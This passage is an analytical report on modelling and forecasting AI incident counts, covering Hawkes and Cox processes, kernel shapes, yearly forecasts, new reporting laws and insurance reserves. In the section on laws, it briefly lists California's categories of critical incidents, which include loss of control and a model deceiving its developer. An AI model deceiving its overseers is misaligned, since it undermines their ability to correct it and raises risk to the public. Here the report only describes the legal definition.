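In practice, three fixed rates are enough to approximate the power law. If 55% of triggered incidents have a mean delay of 8 days, 30% a mean of 70 days and 15% a mean of 1,500 days, the share still to come never differs from the power law by more than four percentage points, or eight incidents out of 200. The lognormal stays within three points of the power law from the second week onwards.

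Reporting delays have almost the same shape, since the distribution that Abraham and colleagues fitted to vehicle incidents puts 12% of reports more than a year after the event. A Hawkes model fitted to reports could therefore show "influence" that fades over years even if only the news coverage lasted that long.

Growth and undetected duplicates can mislead in a similar way. If the model assumes a constant background rate, growth looks like triggering that lasts for years, and duplicates look like triggering that lasts for days. A single exponential cannot fit both timescales but a power law can, so the power law would fit better even if no incident had influenced another.

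Long quiet stretches are not evidence for a power-law kernel either. *A Class of Markovian Self-Reinforcing Processes with Power-Law Distributions* (Bulanchuk, Koay and Romani, 2025) points out that the gaps between events in a standard Hawkes process cannot follow a power law indefinitely. The intensity never drops below the background rate μ, so the chance of a gap longer than t is at most e^(−μt).

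Both a varying rate and the model that Bulanchuk and colleagues propose can produce power-law gaps between events. In the model's simplest version, the rate jumps to the same value after every event and then declines until the next one. The gaps have a power-law tail even though events before the latest one have no effect on the rate. For AI incidents, growth in the rate is a more ordinary explanation, since the long gaps would come mostly from the early years and the short ones from recent years.

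### A fair test

Research on motorway accidents offers a good model for such a test. In *A non-parametric Hawkes process model of primary and secondary accidents*, Kalair, Connaughton and Alaimo Di Loro (2020) studied a year of accidents on the M25, London's orbital motorway. They let the background rate vary with the time of day, the day of the week and the location, and follow a long-term trend. They estimated the shape of the kernel from the data instead of choosing a formula. Self-excitation accounted for 6–7% of the data, with effects lasting around 100 minutes and reaching about a kilometre. The results were consistent when they kept only the incidents that had slowed traffic sharply.

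AI incidents are probably too sparse to reveal the shape of a long tail in this way. A more realistic test would fit four kernels: a single exponential, a sum of two or three exponentials, a lognormal and a power law. As in a comparison of Cox and Hawkes models, each would need the same flexible background, exposure data and correction for late reports, and the analyst would compare their likelihoods and their predictions for held-out incidents.

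Two further checks would help. One is to refit the power law with all influence cut off after, say, 90 days. If the score hardly changes, the evidence for the power law came from short delays. The other is to simulate incidents with an exponential kernel and realistic growth, and count how often the whole procedure wrongly selects a power law.

The varying background rate is a harder problem, because dates can distinguish triggering from changes in that rate only when the triggering is shorter-lived than the changes. Influence that lasts for years does not meet that condition, so traced cases of copying would be more useful than a better kernel.

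The record is also short. Checking whether the remaining share of influence falls from 11% at one year to 5% at five years would take much more than five years of consistently collected data. The AI Incident Database opened only in 2020, and its early years contain few incidents.

### Public attention

Attention could lead to more reported AI incidents by giving people ideas to copy and by making journalists more likely to report similar cases. The best-known evidence that attention fades as a power law comes from YouTube. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) analysed daily views of nearly 5 million videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or looked like a Poisson process. The other 500,000 or so had bursts of views that faded roughly as 1/t^p.

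They explain this with a Hawkes process whose kernel is proportional to 1/t^(1+θ), where t is the time between a prompt and a viewing. After a peak, views fade as fast as the kernel only if viewers rarely pass the video on. If each viewer leads to almost one more, views from later rounds of sharing make the decline much slower.

| Type of burst | Predicted p | Predicted p if θ = 0.4 | Most common p observed |
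|---|---|---|---|
| Outside prompt, little sharing | 1 + θ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Outside prompt, much sharing | 1 − θ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Growth by word of mouth | 1 − 2θ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One value of θ matches all three groups, which is impressive. However, Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of views that fell on the busiest day, and a video with over 80% of its views on one day must have declined quickly. That makes the order of the exponents less surprising, though not their exact values. Better evidence is that the videos with the slowest declines had also grown most before their peaks, as the word-of-mouth explanation predicts. The paper does not compare the power law with a lognormal or a sum of exponentials.

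West, Leskovec and Potts (2021), in *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, counted daily mentions of 2,362 public figures in English-language news and on Twitter for a year before and after each person's death. A power law plus a constant, at^(−b) + c, fitted the average curve significantly better than eight alternatives from earlier research, with b = 1.34 for news and 1.54 for Twitter.

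The extra attention was short-lived despite the power law. In the news, it fell below the constant level after 14 days. That level was close to the coverage people had received before they died. By then, on the fitted curve, the extra mentions had dropped to about 3% of their first-day number. If the curve continued indefinitely, 13% of the extra mentions after the first day would come more than a year after the death. But at one year they would add only about 1% to ordinary coverage, too little to notice for most of the people who died.

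Earlier researchers had found that one of the eight alternatives, a sum of two exponentials, described attention over many years to scientific papers, patents, songs, films and athletes better than a single exponential or a lognormal. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) argues that a model built for yearly data would not suit daily changes, and proposes a different two-phase curve for views of Wikipedia pages. The best curve therefore seems to depend on the time scale and on what researchers count as attention. These results don't justify assuming a particular kernel for AI incidents, whose delays could range from days to years.

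### Sightings of software flaws

Software vulnerabilities are closer to AI incidents, because the data are sparse and people exploit flaws after reading about them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) tried to forecast how often a given flaw would be sighted in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*. A sighting can be an online discussion, a published method of attack or a sign that someone is exploiting the flaw.

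For flaws whose sightings had already peaked, they recommend an exponential decline towards a constant level, ae^(−bt) + c, as a simple short-term forecast. This worked reasonably well for recent flaws but not for CVE-2022-26134, a 2022 flaw with a long history of sightings. They do not test a power law.

The failure of the exponential in that case is weak evidence for a long tail. The flaw had new bursts of sightings long after its disclosure, which neither an exponential nor a power law would fit, because both decline steadily. New attack campaigns or changes in scanning could have caused the bursts. Most of the other series were far too short to test for a long tail, since Bonhomme and Dulaunoy often had only 10 to 30 days of data per flaw.

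### Do self-driving cars improve as a power law?

The most detailed work on AI reliability concerns disengagements, in which a self-driving car's software or its safety driver decides that the driver should take over. Most disengagements harm nobody. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies 479 disengagements that four companies reported to California between December 2017 and November 2019. It treats the disengagements as independent, given the miles each car drove, and examines how the rate per mile changed over time.

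They compared three standard formulas with a spline, a flexible curve that can take almost any shape. In one formula, the Musa–Okumoto model, the rate falls as 1/(t + c), as in Omori's law. In the other two, Gompertz and Weibull, it eventually falls faster than any power law. The table shows how far each model's AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, was above the lowest, which is the best. Differences of less than about two mean little.

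| Company | Musa–Okumoto (power law) | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | best |
| Cruise | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | best |
| Pony AI | 20.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | best |
| Zoox | best | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The power law ranked first only for Zoox, where its fitted curve was flat. It ranked first because a constant rate described the data well and the power law had fewer parameters than the other formulas. For Waymo, the three formulas were practically tied, and all three curves stayed within the 95% band around the spline.

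Pony AI's estimated rate fell from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.1, but all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. The steep early fall may reflect how the company used those two cars more than improvements in its software.

For some companies, it is uncertain whether the rate declined at all. Pan, Hong and Xie re-analysed the same disengagements by month and allowed for more variation than a Poisson process would produce. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI. Waymo's decline of 2% a month was indistinguishable from no change, and Zoox's rate was flat. We cannot determine the shape of a decline from data in which no decline is clear.

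These curves also describe calendar time, whereas Duane's law concerns accumulated use. Hong and colleagues cite earlier studies that related disengagements per mile to total miles driven, which is closer to Duane's approach. An incident database alone is not enough for either kind of analysis, because it does not record use.

### Month-to-month memory in AI incidents

For AI incidents themselves, the most relevant result is a forecasting model that Abraham and colleagues fitted to monthly vehicle incidents. The model, an ARIMA(0,1,1), describes the change in the count from one month to the next. If y_t is the count in month t and e_t is that month's unpredictable part, the fitted model is

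**y_t − y_(t−1) = e_t − 0.954 e_(t−1)**

The large negative coefficient may look like a strong link between months, but it mostly comes from taking differences. Suppose the counts had no memory at all, so that y_t was a constant plus e_t. The change between months would then be

**y_t − y_(t−1) = e_t − e_(t−1)**

The coefficient would be −1, close to the estimate of −0.954. An unusually busy month is followed by a fall simply because the next month is ordinary.

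Abraham and colleagues conclude that shocks disappear almost completely within a month. In their model, one unexpected incident raises the forecast for every later month by 0.046 incidents. This small effect is permanent because the model allows the average level to drift, and the model does not include influence that fades gradually.

The model also explains almost none of the variation. Its errors have a variance of 0.75, the same as that of the monthly counts. A normal distribution with that variance that treats months as independent would have a log-likelihood of about −163.2, compared with −163.0 for the ARIMA(0,1,1) and −163.3 for a model in which each month's count depends on the previous one. These figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the researchers adjusted the latest months for late reports, but accounting for earlier months clearly improves the fit very little.

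This is evidence against strong persistence in the vehicle record, but weak influence could easily go undetected. Over 128 months, the correlation between neighbouring months would have to exceed about 0.17 to stand out clearly from chance. At the observed average of 0.62 incidents a month, an exponential kernel with n = 0.2 and a median delay of 14 days would produce a correlation of only about 0.09. With the power-law kernel, the correlation between counts a year apart would be roughly 0.001.

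Monthly counts also hide any triggering within a month. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) points out this risk of coarse grouping. With the exponential kernel above, about half of the directly triggered incidents would fall in the same month as the incident that triggered them.

Vehicle crashes are also unlikely to show slow imitation, since nobody sets out to copy a crash. Voice-cloning scams would be a better subject, because a script can stay online and work for years. A test would need the dates when the scams took place and some evidence of where each gang got its script.

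## How well can these models forecast incident counts?

The main published forecast of yearly AI incident totals uses a Poisson regression, a simpler model than a Cox or Hawkes process. A team built it at a forecasting hackathon in November 2025 and predicted 302 incidents for that year. Stanford HAI later counted 362. Most of the uncertainty in such a forecast is about the overall level of recorded incidents. Self-excitation matters much more for forecasts of the next few weeks than for yearly totals.

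### A forecast from November 2025

The team started from the AI Incident Database's yearly totals and assumed that they would grow at a steady rate, with a change of trend in 2021. In simplified form, the model is

**ln(expected incidents in year t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)**

The last term lets growth speed up after 2021. The team gave recent years more weight and adjusted the results so the total could not fall from one year to the next. They obtained ranges by simulating many futures with negative binomial variation, which is wider than Poisson variation.

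The model was tested by forecasting incident counts for 2022, 2023 and 2024, each as if from the start of that year. The baseline forecast multiplied the average count over the previous three years by the average recent growth rate.

| Year | Recorded in the team's data | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
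| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the baseline. But the baseline was closer in two of the three years, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The baseline is a three-year average, so it lags when totals grow quickly. A tougher baseline would apply the previous year's growth rate again. For 2024, that method gives a forecast of 227 incidents, an error of 12, which is practically the same as the model's error that year.

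The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the team placed the change of trend in 2021 after seeing the later rise. A forecaster at the start of 2022 would have had little reason to put a break there.

The reported coverage is even weaker evidence. All three recorded totals fell inside the model's 90% ranges, but the team had tuned the width of the ranges on those same three years. With a slightly lower setting, the 2023 total fell outside its range. Even without tuning, three correct results would be weak evidence, because ranges that contain the total only half the time would still contain all three totals one time in eight.

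The median forecasts for later years are 438 incidents in 2026, 628 in 2027 and 1,902 in 2030. They imply annual growth of 43% to 45%, almost the same as the 44% growth in the team's total from 2023 to 2024. The 90% range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500. The team describes this as a six- to elevenfold increase, measured from the 2024 total of 215. Measured from the model's forecast of 302 for 2025, the increase is four- to eightfold.

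That range is probably too narrow. Starting from 302, it corresponds to steady growth of 33% to 53% a year, and Stanford's totals grew by 55% in 2025. The team acknowledges that the model leaves out new policies and assumes that incidents will keep increasing, although growth should slow once most people who want to use AI already do.

The forecasts for individual categories need even more caution. In the model, malicious misuse grows fastest, from 76 incidents in 2025 to 691 in 2030, but the model is designed to give extra weight to categories whose share has recently surged. A language model assigns the categories, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers to test how consistently they classify incidents. If MIT switched to a different language model, some categories could grow or shrink without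 any change in the incidents.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The forecast for 2025 should have been the easiest, because the team made it in November and could scale up the incidents already recorded that year. Booth reports that by October the year's count had passed the total for 2024. The forecast was still too low, at 302 incidents against Stanford's count of 362. Under a plain Poisson forecast with a mean of 302, the standard deviation would be 17.4 and the chance of 362 or more incidents would be less than one in a thousand.

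The two numbers measure slightly different things, however. The team counted 215 incidents for 2024, but months earlier Stanford had published a figure of 233. The team kept only incidents that it could match to MIT's labels, which probably explains the gap. If its data missed the same share of incidents in 2025, a forecast of 302 would correspond to about 327 by Stanford's count.

| Comparison for 2025 | Forecast | Recorded | Miss, in Poisson standard deviations |
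|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 302 | 362 | 3.5 |
| Forecast adjusted for the smaller dataset | 327 | 362 | 1.9 |
| The same, with incidents that editors added by July 2026 | 327 | about 400 | 4.0 |

Whether the forecast missed badly or tolerably depends on the choice of data. For a forecast to be scored fairly, its target needs to be defined exactly, for example as "incidents with an event date in 2026 that are in the database on 1 April 2027".

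It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2026. The AI Incident Database gained 467 entries between the start of February and mid-November, but many describe incidents from earlier years. Of the 119 dated entries that Atherton lists first for May to July, 72 (about 60%) describe incidents that happened in 2026. If that share held for the whole period, the database would have had about 280 incidents from 2026 by mid-November, plus a few that editors added in January. The share was probably higher in the autumn, when more of the year had passed.

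The total for 2026 could therefore still reach the forecast of 438, or about 475 in Stanford's terms, once editors add the rest of the year's incidents and the usual late discoveries. Editors added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton, or 34 a month, and have added about 60 a month since August 2026. The 2026 total would end up well above the forecast if all of that increase came from new incidents, but it could end up below if the increase came from editors working through old material.

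### Which uncertainty matters over a year?

Suppose that a forecaster expects 400 incidents next year. The variance formulas from the earlier sections show how far the total could stray under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Standard deviation | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson process with a known rate | 20 | 367–433 |
| Hawkes process with n = 0.5 and a known background rate | 40 | about 335–470 |
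| Lognormal level for the year with s = 0.3, no triggering | 124 | about 230–630 |
| Lognormal level and n = 0.5 together | 129 | about 225–645 |

Uncertainty about the level is the largest source of spread in the forecast. Once the model includes it, adding a branching ratio of 0.5 raises the standard deviation by only 5 incidents. A 9% uncertainty about the level (s = 0.09) adds as much variance as that branching ratio.

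The value s = 0.3 is an assumption. After allowing for Poisson scatter, the forecast errors for 2022 to 2025 suggest a smaller value of roughly 0.12, which would make the standard deviation about 52. But that estimate comes from four years in which growth happened to be fairly steady, and the model's forecasts were too low in all four.

Incident counts would be hard to forecast even with a larger database. The OECD monitor records about 4,000 events a year. At that volume, the standard deviation is 1.6% of the total under a Poisson model and 3.2% under a Hawkes model, but a level with s = 0.3 still leaves an uncertainty of about 31%. Random variation shrinks relative to the total as the database grows, but a change in AI use or press coverage still matters because it affects most of the entries at once.

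A wider range spreads its probability over more outcomes, so it is not automatically a better forecast. One way to compare forecasts is by the probability each gave to the actual count. For the 362 incidents of 2025, a Poisson forecast with a mean of 302 gave a probability of about 0.00008. A lognormal forecast with the same centre and s = 0.3 gave about 0.003, nearly 40 times as much. If the total had been 305, the Poisson forecast would have given it a much higher probability than the lognormal forecast.

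#### Where self-excitation helps

A Hawkes model can be much more useful over short periods. In the invented scam category, the average is 0.4 incidents a day, with n = 0.5 and β = 0.2. If a burst has just doubled the intensity to 0.8, the excess of 0.4 fades at a rate of β(1 − n), or 0.1 a day, so the burst will lead to 0.4/0.1 = 4 extra incidents in total.

| Forecast period | Usual number of incidents | Expected after the burst | Increase |
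|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.8 | 4.8 | 72% |
| 30 days | 12 | 15.8 | 32% |
| 1 year | 146 | 150 | 3% |

Someone staffing a fraud hotline next week would want to know about the burst, but someone planning a regulator's budget could ignore it.

In a Cox process, a high rate can help predict incident counts further ahead. If the rate has Year B's spread and its deviations halve every three months, a rate at twice its median implies about a quarter more incidents than average over the following year. An annual forecast therefore depends more on whether a burst comes from a lasting change in the rate than on exactly how incidents trigger one another.

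### Laws that could break the series

Some changes in reporting have known start dates. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act has rules for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares the definitions and most of the deadlines.

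| Law | Deadline for a report | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents" with frontier models |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The same, under California's definition |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Serious incidents |

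The EU's duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, which may delay that break.

The state laws will probably add few incidents directly. California's definition covers four situations: access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. Voice-cloning scams, false arrests and invented court citations, which are common in the AI Incident Database, would normally fall outside all four. The EU's definition is wider and includes breaches of fundamental rights, so a false arrest might qualify there.

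Most of these reports will not be public either. California exempts individual reports from public-records requests. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but the information will be anonymous and aggregated, so an editor cannot use it to create a dated entry for each incident. The EU's reports go to national authorities, and the Act creates no public register of them.

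The laws could still change the public counts indirectly. A company that has to investigate an incident for a regulator may also publish it, and journalists may ask about cases that appear in a summary. There could be a very large number of unpublished incidents. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that AI companies had logged tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. If there were 20,000 and the database added 1% of them, it would gain 200 entries, more than half of Stanford's total for 2025.

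A forecaster can build such a break into the model by adding a term to the logarithm of the rate:

**ln λ(t) = a + f(t) + δ × (1 after the law takes effect, 0 before)**

If a law raised the reporting probability from 10% to 15%, δ would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The forecast has to become wider because the size of the law's effect isn't known in advance, even though its date is. Giving δ a standard deviation of 0.2 raises s from 0.3 to 0.36, and the standard deviation around an expected 400 incidents rises from 124 to about 150. After a few months of data, the model could estimate δ, though a product launch in the same month as the law would make that estimate less reliable.

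The number of mandatory reports will also depend on how well companies detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that improves its monitors will find more incidents and may have to file more reports, even if its systems fail no more often. It would be best to keep the mandatory reports as a separate series and compare it with the news-based one, as Abraham and colleagues did with California's collisions.

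### What insurers need

An insurer wants to know how much it will pay in claims, which depends on the number of claims and the size of each. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) explains the standard calculation and applies it to software subscriptions. Premiums must exceed the expected total loss for the year by a safety margin. The insurer must also hold enough in reserve that the total loss has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding premiums plus reserve.

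An insurer would need very different reserves under the same three models, even though each expects 400 incidents a year. Suppose each incident leads to a claim for exactly $50,000, so the expected loss is $20 million, and the insurer collects $22 million in premiums. To survive all but the worst year in 200, it would need a reserve of about $0.6 million under the Poisson model, $3.5 million under the Hawkes model with n = 0.5, and $20 million if the year's level is lognormal with s = 0.3. An insurer that fitted a Poisson model to a few calm years could therefore hold far too small a reserve.

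#### When customers share a model

Insurance works because independent losses average out. With n similar policies, each with a loss of variance σ², and a correlation r between any two of them, the variance of the average loss per policy is

**σ²/n + rσ²(n − 1)/n**

As the insurer adds customers, the variance shrinks towards zero if r is zero, but it never falls below rσ² if r is positive.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 10 a year, with a standard deviation of about 3. But if all the companies build their products on the same AI model, their claims may not be independent. Say half of each company's risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a fault in the model that hits every company at once, on average once in 200 years. The insurer still expects about 10 claims a year, but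 the standard deviation rises to about 70, because there are about five claims in a normal year and 1,000 in a year when the fault occurs. Insuring another 1,000 companies that use the same model would double the number of claims in that bad year.

This is an extreme Cox process, and it is hard to detect from past data. An insurer with 20 years of records would have a 90% chance of the bad year not being among them, in which case its claims would look independent and unusually cheap.

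Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, regard this concentration on a few AI models as the one truly new problem for insurers. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, relying mostly on insurers' public statements. Insurers say several products cover invented output, bias or declining accuracy in a single customer's system. None publicly covers the combined loss when one model fails for many customers. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who calls it "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". An insurer can't estimate that risk from incident dates alone, because it also needs to know which customers depend on which model.

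#### Why public counts cannot set a price

A loss frequency is the number of losses divided by the number of insured people or companies, and public databases supply neither. Suppose a database lists 50 deepfake frauds in a year among a million companies that might buy cover, with an average loss of $200,000. The expected loss per company would be $10 if the database recorded every fraud, $100 if it recorded one in ten, and $1,000 if it recorded one in a hundred. Nobody knows which is closest. Mengesha and colleagues consider database counts a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, but premiums based on a lower bound could be far too low to cover an insurer's losses.

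Losses vary even more in size. Atherton's list for May to July includes a man in Indore who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, a woman in Ontario who lost $14,000 to a fake celebrity video and a pensioner who lost nearly $1 million. Leung and colleagues cite a deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Each counts as one incident, but Arup's loss was about 12,500 times the one in Indore. Large losses are also more likely to reach the news, so the average published loss would be too high an estimate of a typical claim.

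An incident may not lead to an insurance claim. Leung and colleagues describe many older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, so a payout for a faked video call may depend on how a court reads the words "social engineering". Insurers' own records are a better basis for prices than public incident databases, because they list every policy, the amount of each claim and the date the customer reported it. Insurers also receive some reports late, and actuaries routinely set money aside for losses that have happened but that nobody has claimed yet. Public databases can still help insurers think of ways their customers might lose money, particularly through kinds of harm that have not yet led to a claim.
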